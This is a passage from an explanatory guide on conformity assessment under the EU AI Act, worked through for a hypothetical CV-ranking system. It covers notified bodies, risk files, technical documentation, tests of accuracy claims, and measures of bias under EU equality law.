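A testing company usually begins with accreditation, in which a national accreditation body confirms that the company is competent for a particular kind of assessment. Jacobs and colleagues report that, for Annex VII, the association of European accreditation bodies prefers the product-certification standard ISO/IEC 17065, because the work includes examining technical documentation as well as auditing a management system.

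To become a notified body, a company must apply to the notifying authority of its member state, even if it is already accredited. The authority checks the company's independence, staff, procedures and insurance. The company may not offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, giving full details of the assessment activities and types of AI systems concerned, as SpringLex's *Article 30 Notification procedure* sets out. The new notified body can start work if nobody objects within two weeks, or within two months if it relied on evidence other than accreditation.

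In 2026, the European Union added Annex XIV, a list of codes that show what each body is competent to assess. Codes for the use or product combine with codes for the technology.

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in regulated products, with one code for each entry remaining in Annex I, Section A |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
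| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, and search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text, or on images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Emerging technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI |

A provider of software that detects emotions in recorded phone calls would look for a body with codes AIB 0203 and AIH 0202. If the software runs on a general-purpose model, the body would need AIH 0301. The list is less clear about an agent built on such a model. The agent seems to fit both AIH 0301 and AIH 0401, so a provider would be safest with a body that holds both. The list has no code for recruitment, credit scoring or any other use in points 2 to 8, because no notified body assesses them.

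It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of them, with each body's number and activities, so a provider should check it before signing a contract. The visible progress has been in accreditation. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for all three kinds of biometric system, and described itself as the first such body. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, reported a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three kinds. Neither announcement mentions designation as a notified body.

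Companies also sell other forms of outside review. In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A good report from such a scheme can support a provider's technical documentation, but it cannot replace the certificate under Annex VII, which a designated body must issue.

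The supply of assessors could easily become a bottleneck. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but member states were late setting up their conformity assessment arrangements. To speed things up, the amendment lets a testing body submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for such a procedure. A body already working under several product laws needs only one AI Act designation.

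The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, will require assessors at about the same time. Member states must strive to have enough notified bodies under that law by 11 December 2026 "to avoid bottlenecks and hindrances to market entry" (SpringLex, *Article 35 Notification*). Some of the same firms will probably want to do both kinds of work, and they will recruit from the same small pool of people who can test software.

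### When the AI Office takes charge

The 2026 amendment changed the procedure for some providers that need a third-party assessment. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, now has exclusive responsibility for two groups of systems. The first is systems based on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group as the system. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

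If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing it before release. In practice this should mainly concern biometrics. A company that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to sell emotion-recognition software would apply to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment immediately if it performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly.

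This arrangement makes private assessors less dependent on repeat business from the firms they assess, because the Commission assigns the work and can withdraw it. The amendment does not specify whether the provider may still propose a particular body, as other biometrics providers can, and much of the benefit depends on that. The arrangement also creates a new conflict of interest, because if a system that passed later causes harm, the AI Office will have to investigate a product whose assessment was its own responsibility.

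Article 75(1e) does not add a third-party assessment requirement where Article 43 has none. If a company built a CV-ranking system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the system, but the company would still carry out the conformity assessment by internal control.

### Whether providers should judge their own systems

The obvious objection to self-assessment under Annex VI is that a firm that has spent two years building a product is a poor judge of whether it is good enough to sell. This objection applies to systems used in policing, asylum, schooling and credit, where the people affected can rarely refuse to take part and seldom see the documentation.

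Market surveillance authorities can still demand the provider's documentation and data sets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities. But a right to inspect deters careless work only if inspections are likely, and authorities check few products of any kind. An inspector also cannot fix gaps in the documentation by reading it, and the provider who wrote it may have left out a test that would have gone badly.

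Defenders of internal control also point to liability. The provider takes legal responsibility when it signs the declaration, and breaches of its duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for smaller firms). Jacobs and colleagues add that a CE marking gives no protection against product liability claims. The risk of such claims should make a lift manufacturer more careful, but it gives A much less incentive, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination on its own. A rejected applicant would usually sue B, the employer, under equality law, and A might never appear in court.

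The shortage of assessors is a better argument, and experience with medical devices supports it. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines under its new medical device rules to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, largely because notified bodies could not issue certificates fast enough. Hospitals risked losing products they relied on. If every exam-marking tool and credit model in Europe needed a certificate by December 2027, a similar backlog could develop on a larger scale, with far fewer experienced assessors.

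A shortage of notified body capacity justifies internal control only while the shortage lasts. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to bring the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III under all or part of Annex VII by delegated act. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will struggle to gather the evidence for that decision without systematic outside checks of self-assessed systems.

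The best-known case from another sector gives reason to doubt that notified bodies would do better. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The Court held that the notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but did have to act on signs that a device might not comply.

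Annex VII improves on that in one respect, since an assessor that doubts the provider's tests must run its own. Its audit rules look weaker than those in current medical device law, which requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, while Annex VII mentions only periodic audits. Payment is also a concern, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the firms they assess.

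PIP committed deliberate fraud, but most AI failures will be more ordinary, such as a test set that resembles the training data too closely or a group of applicants that nobody thought to examine. An outsider with access to the data has a good chance of finding those. The critics are right that internal control leaves a gap, but a certificate based on paperwork and announced visits would close only part of it. For a ranker like A's, independent tests on new data would probably protect applicants more than a notified body's approval of A's procedures.

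### The route for firm A

A's ranker falls under point 4 of Annex III, so A uses internal control and needs no notified body. Before it releases a new ranker on or after 2 December 2027, it should work in this order:

1. Freeze the version it intends to release, and give it an identifier that appears in the test results, the documentation and the declaration.
2. Check the quality management system against Article 17. If A is a small or medium-sized enterprise, it can apply this requirement in proportion to its size, and it may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.
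3. Judge the ranker against each requirement in Articles 8 to 15, and record what A used in place of a harmonised standard and why it was adequate.
4. Compare the documentation with what the engineers actually did, and with the plan for monitoring after release.
5. Sign the declaration, affix the CE marking and register the ranker.

The Act does not specify who inside A must carry out the assessment. A should choose someone who did not build the ranker and whose bonus does not depend on the launch date, and give that person the power to stop the release. An auditor can learn a lot from whether that person has ever used this power. A file in which every requirement passed at the first attempt, just before the launch, deserves a closer look than one that records some failures and how A fixed them.

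New features can change the route. Suppose A adds video interviews, and software that estimates each applicant's age from their face so that A can monitor the ranking for age bias. The age estimation probably counts as biometric categorisation under point 1 of Annex III. Unless A could apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full, it would then need a notified body with the right codes, and would have to wait its turn for an assessment before releasing the update.

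## Checking the risk file, the technical documentation and the system's performance

Five articles of the AI Act produce most of the paperwork in an assessment and nearly all of the measurements. They cover risk management (Article 9), technical documentation (Article 11), logs (Article 12), instructions for use (Article 13), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). Whether the auditor works for firm A, for employer B or for a public authority, the evidence to ask A for is much the same:

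- the risk register, which lists the risks and the measures against them, with its earlier versions
- the technical documentation and the instructions for use
- the test plan, with the date on which A set its thresholds, and the raw results behind each reported figure
- a sample of logs, and the complaints A has received from customers
- agreements with the suppliers of models and other components
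- access to the version on sale, so that the auditor can run new CVs through it

Access to the ranker matters most, because a set of documents can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

An auditor can usefully start by picking a claim from the instructions and tracing it back through the file. If A promises that the ranker can handle CVs in German, A should have a German test set, a result, a threshold and a risk entry for poor performance in German. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, calls for the same traceability between designs, test results, risks and requirements. An auditor will probably learn more from tracing three or four claims this way than from reading the file from page one.

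### The risk management cycle

Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" that lasts as long as the system does. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* gives A the following work:

1. List the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the ranker as intended. For example, it might mark down people with gaps in their careers, many of whom were caring for children.
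2. Estimate how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. A recruiter with 300 applications might reject everyone below rank 20 unread.
3. Add any risks that come to light after release, through monitoring.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.
5. Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole.
6. Test the ranker before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that A defined beforehand.

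The measures have an order of preference. A must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. For the career gaps, it could stop the ranker from using employment dates. If some risk remains, A adds controls, such as sending the affected CVs to a recruiter without a score. It must also give customers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. In weak risk files, the provider skips straight to a warning because it costs less than a redesign. Wherever a warning is the only measure, an auditor should ask what design change A considered and why it was not feasible.

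A may leave out risks that it cannot reasonably reduce through design or technical information, such as an interviewer's own prejudice, but it should include misuse. One clause of Article 9 limits the measures to risks from intended use, but a later paragraph refers to all the risks A has identified and evaluated, so it is safer to read the Article as covering misuse too.

The Act does not define an "acceptable" remaining risk or specify who decides. Many firms multiply a score for likelihood by a score for severity, which works poorly for fundamental rights. A might rate a parsing error that wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand as unlikely, but across 400,000 applicants it would affect 400 people. An auditor can ask who accepted the risk and on what grounds, and whether A considered under-18s and other vulnerable groups, as Article 9 requires. Under-18s are relevant here because employers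 use the ranker to fill apprenticeships.

### What the technical documentation must contain

Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to check this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents in nine points, the second of which is by far the longest.

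| Annex IV point | Adequate | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | The exact version, how it relates to earlier ones, and the other software it works with | A brochure without a version number |
| 2. Design | What the ranker optimises for, the assumptions and trade-offs behind it, and how A used outside models | "State-of-the-art machine learning" |
| 2. Data | Where the CVs came from, and how A selected, cleaned and labelled them | "A large and diverse data set" |
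| 2. Testing and security | Test logs, reports that the responsible people dated and signed, and the security measures in place | A slide with one accuracy figure |
| 3. Functioning and limits | Accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and human oversight measures | "Results may vary" |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Why A weighs a missed good applicant as it does against a promoted weak one | A textbook definition of accuracy |
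| 5. Risk management | The actual risks, measures and decisions | A procedure with no risks in it |
| 6. Changes | Each relevant change, with its reason and the tests A repeated | "Bug fixes and improvements" |
| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards A applied or, without them, a detailed account of its own solutions | A list of ISO numbers |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy for the version on sale | A copy for last year's version |
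| 9. Monitoring after release | What A measures, how often, and which result makes it act | A promise to monitor performance |

Point 7 will need more work than its length in the Annex suggests, because most of the harmonised standards are still missing. For point 9, the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the rules for recruitment systems start to apply, so A should draft its plan before then and adjust it afterwards.

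The 2026 amendment extended the simplified form for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the Commission has to create this form, firms that choose the simplified option must use it, and notified bodies must accept it. The form simplifies the description but leaves the requirements unchanged, so an auditor should expect shorter answers from a small firm but the same evidence that the ranker works. *TechOps* (2025) provides ready-made templates with sections on deployment, testing and incidents, among others, though a completed template can still be empty in the sense of the table.

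Ordinary software documentation falls far short of all this. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) evaluated a tool that reads a system's documentation and adapts the Act's requirements to it. They tested it on two open-source systems, a CV ranker and a program that analyses medical scans. Of the 44 facts it looked for, such as the system's field of use and degree of autonomy, the tool could not determine 38 for the CV ranker and 39 for the scan program. The gap is very large, although nobody had written those documents with the Act in mind, the tool may have overlooked some facts, and others concern banned practices that a developer has little reason to mention.

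The tool's draft requirements did better. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37, and a majority found nearly all correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. The experts came from the researchers' own network, and they compared the drafts with the Act's wording, which is easier than checking whether a system complies. A firm could reasonably use such a tool to draft its questions, but its engineers would have to answer most of them.

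### Logs and instructions for use

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs: spotting risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The provider of a CV ranker therefore has to work out for itself what the system should record.

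To test the logs, an auditor can pick ten rejected applicants from B's records and ask A and B to reconstruct each case. They should be able to find the version of the ranker, the input, the score and the time. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* also recommends unique identifiers for data sets and training runs, so that engineers can trace a strange output back to the data behind it. The Act requires firms to keep logs for at least six months. A discrimination claim can take longer to reach court, so B may want to keep some records beyond six months, as far as data protection law allows.

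The instructions for use matter because B cannot see how A built the ranker. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, known risks, oversight measures and maintenance, among other things. They must also be "comprehensible to deployers". An auditor can easily test this by giving them to a recruiter who has never used the ranker, then asking what a score of 74 means and for which vacancies nobody should rely on it. If the recruiter can't answer, the instructions don't meet the requirement.

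The instructions B receives may also contain less information than A has on file. Annex IV requires A to document accuracy for specific groups, but Article 13 requires A to pass on those figures only "when appropriate". B should ask for them in the contract.

### Testing a claim of 92% accuracy

Suppose A's instructions state that the ranker is 92% accurate. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires A to declare the accuracy level and metrics in those instructions. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of correct predictions. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that the Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system performs its task. They identify four choices that a provider must make and defend: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold.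 They expect the forthcoming standard on accuracy to guide the procedure but leave the acceptable level mostly to providers.

An auditor therefore has to find out what A counted as correct. Suppose the ranker labels each applicant suitable or unsuitable, and A counts a label as correct if it matches the view of a panel of experienced recruiters. The 92% then measures agreement with recruiters, who can be wrong, and not how well anyone later did the job.

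The auditor now collects 500 CVs that A has never seen, has a similar panel judge them, and runs them through the ranker. The ranker gets 450 right, or 90%. With a sample of this size, chance alone typically moves the result by √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result, runs from 87.1% to 92.3%.

A's figure of 92% lies just inside the interval, so the test does not refute it. If the ranker were 92% accurate, a sample of 500 would still produce 450 or fewer correct labels about 6% of the time. The test does not confirm the figure either, since 88% also fits the result, but it is strong evidence against a claim of 95%. To settle the matter, the auditor needs more CVs. If the ranker got 1,800 out of 2,000 right, also 90%, the interval would narrow to between 88.6% and 91.2%, which excludes 92%.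 A should also have reported an interval for its own figure. If that figure came from 276 correct labels out of 300, the interval is about 88% to 95%.

Whether the ranker passes depends on the threshold A set beforehand. With the same 450 correct labels, it passes if A required the lower end of the interval to reach 85% and fails if A required 88%. A firm that chooses its threshold after seeing the result can therefore nearly always pass.

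A system can also have high overall accuracy and still be useless. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never detected it could score about as well. In recruitment, suppose only 40 of the 500 applicants are suitable, and the ranker misses 20 of them and wrongly promotes 30 others. It still gets 450 right, but a program that rejected everybody would get 460 right, which is 92%. The auditor should ask for the share of suitable applicants that the ranker finds (here 50%) and the share of its recommendations that are sound (here 40%).

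Results can differ between groups and between employers. Imagine that 400 of the 500 applicants have domestic degrees and 100 have foreign ones:

| Applicants | Correct labels | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic degrees | 368 of 400 | 92% | 89% to 94% |
| Foreign degrees | 82 of 100 | 82% | 73% to 88% |
| All | 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

A's claim now looks accurate for the first group but not for the second. If half of an employer's applicants have foreign degrees, it should expect about 87%. A may have honestly reported its result from a test set with hardly any foreign degrees and still misled this customer.

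The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the results, because among 20 comparisons at least one will probably look bad by chance. Results for small groups are also imprecise. A group with 18 correct labels out of 20 also scores 90%, but the confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that test sets often represent characteristics such as sex and ethnicity well individually but not in combination. The next section discusses whether a difference between groups amounts to discrimination.

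### Robustness, drift and attacks

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. To test the ranker, an auditor can submit the same CV as a PDF and as a Word file, change the order of its sections, add a few typing errors and run it several times. Systems built on language models may score the same CV differently on different runs. The useful measure is how many people move on or off the shortlist, since a change of two points hardly matters for most applicants.

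Drift is a gradual loss of performance as current data becomes less like the data used to build the model. For example, job titles change, and CVs change when many applicants write them with chatbots. The auditor can compare the ranker's accuracy on recent and older CVs, then run an altered mix of applicants through A's monitoring to see whether anyone notices.

A feedback loop arises when the ranker's output shapes the data it later learns from. If A retrains it on records of successful employees, it learns mostly about people it recommended, because rejected applicants have no job performance to record. One remedy is to have recruiters judge a random sample of CVs without seeing the scores, and to use those judgements in training and testing. The Act's rule on feedback loops covers systems that "continue to learn" after release. A might argue that the rule doesn't apply to a model retrained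 only between versions, but the harm is the same and belongs in the risk register either way.

Article 15 also names attacks that corrupt the training data (data poisoning) or a pre-trained component (model poisoning), use inputs designed to cause mistakes, or extract confidential information. The most obvious attack on a ranker is hiding text in a CV so that a language model treats it as an instruction. An auditor can test for this on a separate copy of the system, and should also check who can alter the training data, where A obtained its components and whether A limits repeated queries. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can, under certain conditions, count as compliance with these cybersecurity rules.

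It is hard to know how much testing is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. Read literally, the requirement to be "as resilient as possible" has no upper limit, while security measures need only be "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks. A sensible auditor would expect the most testing where a failure is both likely and hard for a recruiter to notice.

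### When another company made the model

Many new recruitment tools send CVs to a general-purpose model that the provider did not build and cannot inspect. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to apply the Act to such a system. Academic researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, with examples of evidence for some of them.

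One question is which candidate features A assumes will predict job performance. With a closed model, A can document its prompts and remove items from CVs to see how the scores change. With an open model, it can also analyse how much weight the model gives each feature. The toolkit is useful for planning an audit, but the researchers built it around an abstract system and have not yet tested it with users, so their work doesn't show how many of the 488 questions a real provider could answer.

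Punzi and colleagues trace the main gap to the law. It only requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give firms like A a high-level description of the model and its data. The fuller documentation, which covers training details and the reasons for design choices, is for the AI Office and national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models largely follows the same division. A therefore depends on its written agreement with the supplier, and the AI Office had not yet published the model terms it may recommend for such agreements.

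How much A must document is also disputed. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that a firm using someone else's model does not normally have to document that model's training data, and can largely rely on what the supplier provides. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's rule on the origin of data can cover personal data used to train the underlying model. The first view seems more workable, since A cannot document billions of web pages it has never seen. But if A fine-tunes the model on its own CVs, that reason does not excuse it from documenting them.

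Tests from the outside can replace some of the missing information. They can measure accuracy, consistency and differences between groups without access to the model's parameters. These tests need fresh, unpublished CVs because the supplier may have trained the model on public ones. They are much weaker at showing why the model prefers one applicant to another, or how it will treat kinds of CV not included in the tests.

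The supplier can also change the model without warning, which could make A's test results out of date. A should fix the model version by contract where it can, require notice of changes, and rerun the same few hundred CVs regularly to catch any change it was not told about. If the supplier refuses to give enough information or access, A should look for another supplier. A remains responsible for the ranker's compliance even if the supplier withholds information as a trade secret.

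### Common failures and how to find them

| Failure | Signs in the file |
|---|---|
| A set the threshold after the test | The threshold first appears after the test date, or lies just below the result |
| Risk management stopped at launch | The register has one version but the ranker has had twelve, or complaints have no matching risk entry |
| Warnings replaced design changes | Most of the measures are sentences in the instructions |
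| Training data leaked into the test set | The same applicants appear in both, or results are far better in testing than at customers' sites |
| A reported only its best run | The report covers runs 3 and 7, and nobody can produce the others |
| An average conceals a weak group | The report has one overall figure and no numbers of cases per group |
| Documents contradict each other | The website claims 92%, the instructions "over 90%" and the test report 89% |
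| The supplier changed the model | The file names the model but not its version, or the tests are older than the current version |
| The logs can't explain a decision | They contain scores but no inputs or version numbers |

Any of these could be a clerical error or could invalidate the main result, and the auditor can rarely tell which from the file alone. For example, if applicants appear in both the training and the test data, the auditor should remove them and recalculate the accuracy. If it drops from 92% to 91%, the documentation needs correcting, but if it drops to 80%, the ranker may not be fit for release.

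## Testing for bias and discrimination

In the accuracy test, firm A's ranker did worse for applicants with foreign degrees than for those with domestic ones. Poor data could explain this difference, which could also amount to unlawful discrimination, but the figures alone prove neither. Article 10 of the AI Act requires A, as the provider, to examine its data for bias. EU equality law prohibits employer B from discriminating against applicants, whatever software it uses. An auditor can use the same test results under both laws but has to ask different questions about them.

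### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers the data A uses to train the ranker, to tune it during development (validation data) and to test it. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, the article covers only its test data. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) reproduces the main requirements. Davenport leads the European working group that drafts the standards for them.

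| Requirement | Evidence to ask A for |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Where the CVs came from and what A or its customers told the applicants |
| Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | The labelling instructions, and how often two labellers disagreed |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | A's reasons for treating a past invitation to interview as a sign of ability |
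| Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | A comparison between the data and the applicants that customers expect |
| Suitability for the place and setting of use | Results for each country and type of job |
| Examination for bias, and measures to detect, prevent and mitigate it | The tests, the results and what A changed afterwards |
| Gaps in the data | A list of the gaps and a plan for each |

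Whether training data is "sufficiently representative" depends on the people the system is meant to be used on. Suppose people over 55 wrote 4% of the CVs in A's training data but make up 15% of B's applicants. A should add CVs from people over 55 or show that the ranker works as well for them as for everyone else.

Representative data can still be biased. If an industry hired few women for 20 years, a ranker trained on an accurate sample of its decisions will learn to prefer men. Balanced data doesn't guarantee a fair result either, because the algorithm's design can also favour one group. Although Article 10 is about data sets, A would be wise to test the shortlists too, since Article 9 separately requires it to manage risks to fundamental rights, and a biased shortlist is the most obvious one.

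Article 10 does not name a fairness metric or a threshold, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that the 2026 amendment did not add one. The choice therefore falls to providers, standards bodies and ultimately whoever interprets EU equality law. As a result, an auditor will rarely be able to conclude that a particular ratio breaches Article 10. An auditor can much more easily establish that a provider never looked for bias, left out an obvious group, or found a large gap and did nothing about it.

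### Discrimination in EU law

Three directives cover most discrimination in recruitment. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. Directive 2000/78/EC covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54/EC covers sex. The directives take effect through national laws, which can add grounds, so an auditor also has to check the law of each country where A's customers hire.

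Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected ground. A ranker that took points off for maternity leave would do this. The law permits it only in narrow cases, such as hiring a man to play a male role, although employers have more room to justify treating people differently because of age.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, even if nobody intends it. The rule or practice is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes how Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in France that targeted neither sex. Women made up 93% of the people who saw advertisements for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw advertisements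 for mechanics. In 2025, the Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both found the algorithm's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithm reaches the people most interested in an advertisement.

Many disputes over a CV ranker will be about whether a feature that disadvantages one group is justified. Suppose A's ranker rewards uninterrupted employment, which lowers the scores of many mothers. B has a legitimate aim in using it, to find capable staff. To check whether the feature is necessary, an auditor can remove it and run the ranker again. If the ranker still finds as many suitable applicants and the gap between women and men shrinks, B would struggle to justify keeping the feature.

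EU law has no fixed figure at which a gap becomes discrimination. In the United States, regulators have used a "four-fifths rule" since 1978, under which they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. European courts look at the circumstances. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice said that this gap, a ratio of 0.89, did not appear large enough on its face, but that a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted for years. The test in the current directives is "particular disadvantage", which can be shown without statistics. A finding that a ranker passes the four-fifths rule therefore does not establish whether it discriminates under EU law.

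The burden of proof gives B another reason to test. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains, once there is a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination, B would have to prove that it did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. If neither A nor B can explain the scores, B could easily lose a case that it might have won with better records.

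### Six ways to compare groups

Several measures use four counts for each group. True positives (TP) are qualified applicants on the shortlist, and false negatives (FN) are qualified applicants left off it. False positives (FP) are unqualified applicants on the shortlist, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified applicants left off it. The selection rate is the share of all applicants who reach the shortlist.

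| Measure | Formula or test | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Women's rate ÷ men's rate | Simple, and needs no judgement about who is qualified | Ignores real differences in qualifications |
| Selection-rate difference | Men's rate − women's rate | Shows how many people the gap affects | Two points matter little at a rate of 50% but a lot at 3% |
| Equal true positive rates | TP ÷ (TP + FN) is the same in each group | Qualified people have the same chance in each group | Depends on reliable labels for who is qualified |
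| Equal false positive rates | FP ÷ (FP + TN) is the same in each group | Neither group gets more undeserved places | Also depends on labels, and ignores qualified people who miss out |
| Equal precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) is the same in each group | A place on the shortlist is equally good evidence for everyone | The ranker may still overlook many qualified people in one group |
| Calibration | Among people with score s, the share who are qualified is the same in each group | A score of 74 means the same for everyone | A ranker that gave all women their group's average score could pass |

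The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. If the ranker shortlists 24% of men and 18% of women, women's selection rate is 0.75 times men's. But it rejects 76% of men and 82% of women, so men's rejection rate is 0.93 times women's, which makes the disparity look far less serious. A report should give the rates as well as any ratio.

Equal selection rates can mean passing over better-qualified people. In an example from Napolitano, two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. A tool that recommends 30 people from each group has to include at least ten unqualified people from the second. Defenders of equal selection rates would reply that past discrimination may have shaped who looks qualified.

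All six measures compare groups, so they can miss unfairness to individuals. Individual fairness means that similar people should receive similar results. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) notes that a system designed for group fairness may seem unfair by this standard. A's engineers could close a gap between women and men by adding points to every woman's score, but a woman and a man with the same CV would then receive different scores.

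### A's shortlist

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through A's ranker. It shortlists 240 of the men and 180 of the women, so the selection rates are 24% and 18%. The difference is 6 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold of the American four-fifths rule.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its typical random variation. The overall selection rate is 420 out of 2,000, or 0.21, so the calculation is:

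z = (0.24 − 0.18) / √(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.3

If the ranker treated the two groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 1,000 samples, so chance is a poor explanation. If the sample had only 100 men and 100 women, and the ranker shortlisted 24 men and 18 women, the ratio would still be 0.75 but z would fall to about 1.0. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

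The small sample doesn't show that the ranker is fair. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women's rate to men's runs from 0.44 to 1.29, so the ranker could be severely biased against women or moderately biased against men. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the interval is 0.63 to 0.89. If the true rates are 24% for men and 18% for women, an auditor needs about 720 of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap.

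Many of A's customers will never have that many applicants for one kind of job. A can combine results from several customers, but combined figures can mislead. Imagine that the ranker shortlists 30% of applicants for sales jobs and 10% for design jobs, with no difference between the sexes in either:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 210 of 700 | 120 of 400 |
| Design | 30 of 300 | 60 of 600 |
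| Total | 240 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 |

The totals are the same as before, but here the whole gap arises because more women applied for the jobs with fewer places. An auditor should therefore compare applicants for the same job before attributing the gap to the ranker. An auditor who looks only at totals can also miss bias, because a gap against women in one job can cancel out a gap against men in another.

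### Why the measures conflict

Even a careful provider cannot satisfy every measure at once. In this example, 30% of the women and 40% of the men are qualified, and the ranker has the same precision and the same true positive rate for both:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 400 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 180 | 240 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 45 | 60 |
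| Precision | 180 ÷ 225 = 80% | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% |
| True positive rate | 180 ÷ 300 = 60% | 240 ÷ 400 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 45 ÷ 700 ≈ 6% | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% |
| Selection rate | 22.5% | 30% |

An unqualified man is more likely to reach the shortlist than an unqualified woman, although the ranker is equally precise for both sexes and finds the same share of their qualified applicants. The cause is arithmetic. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

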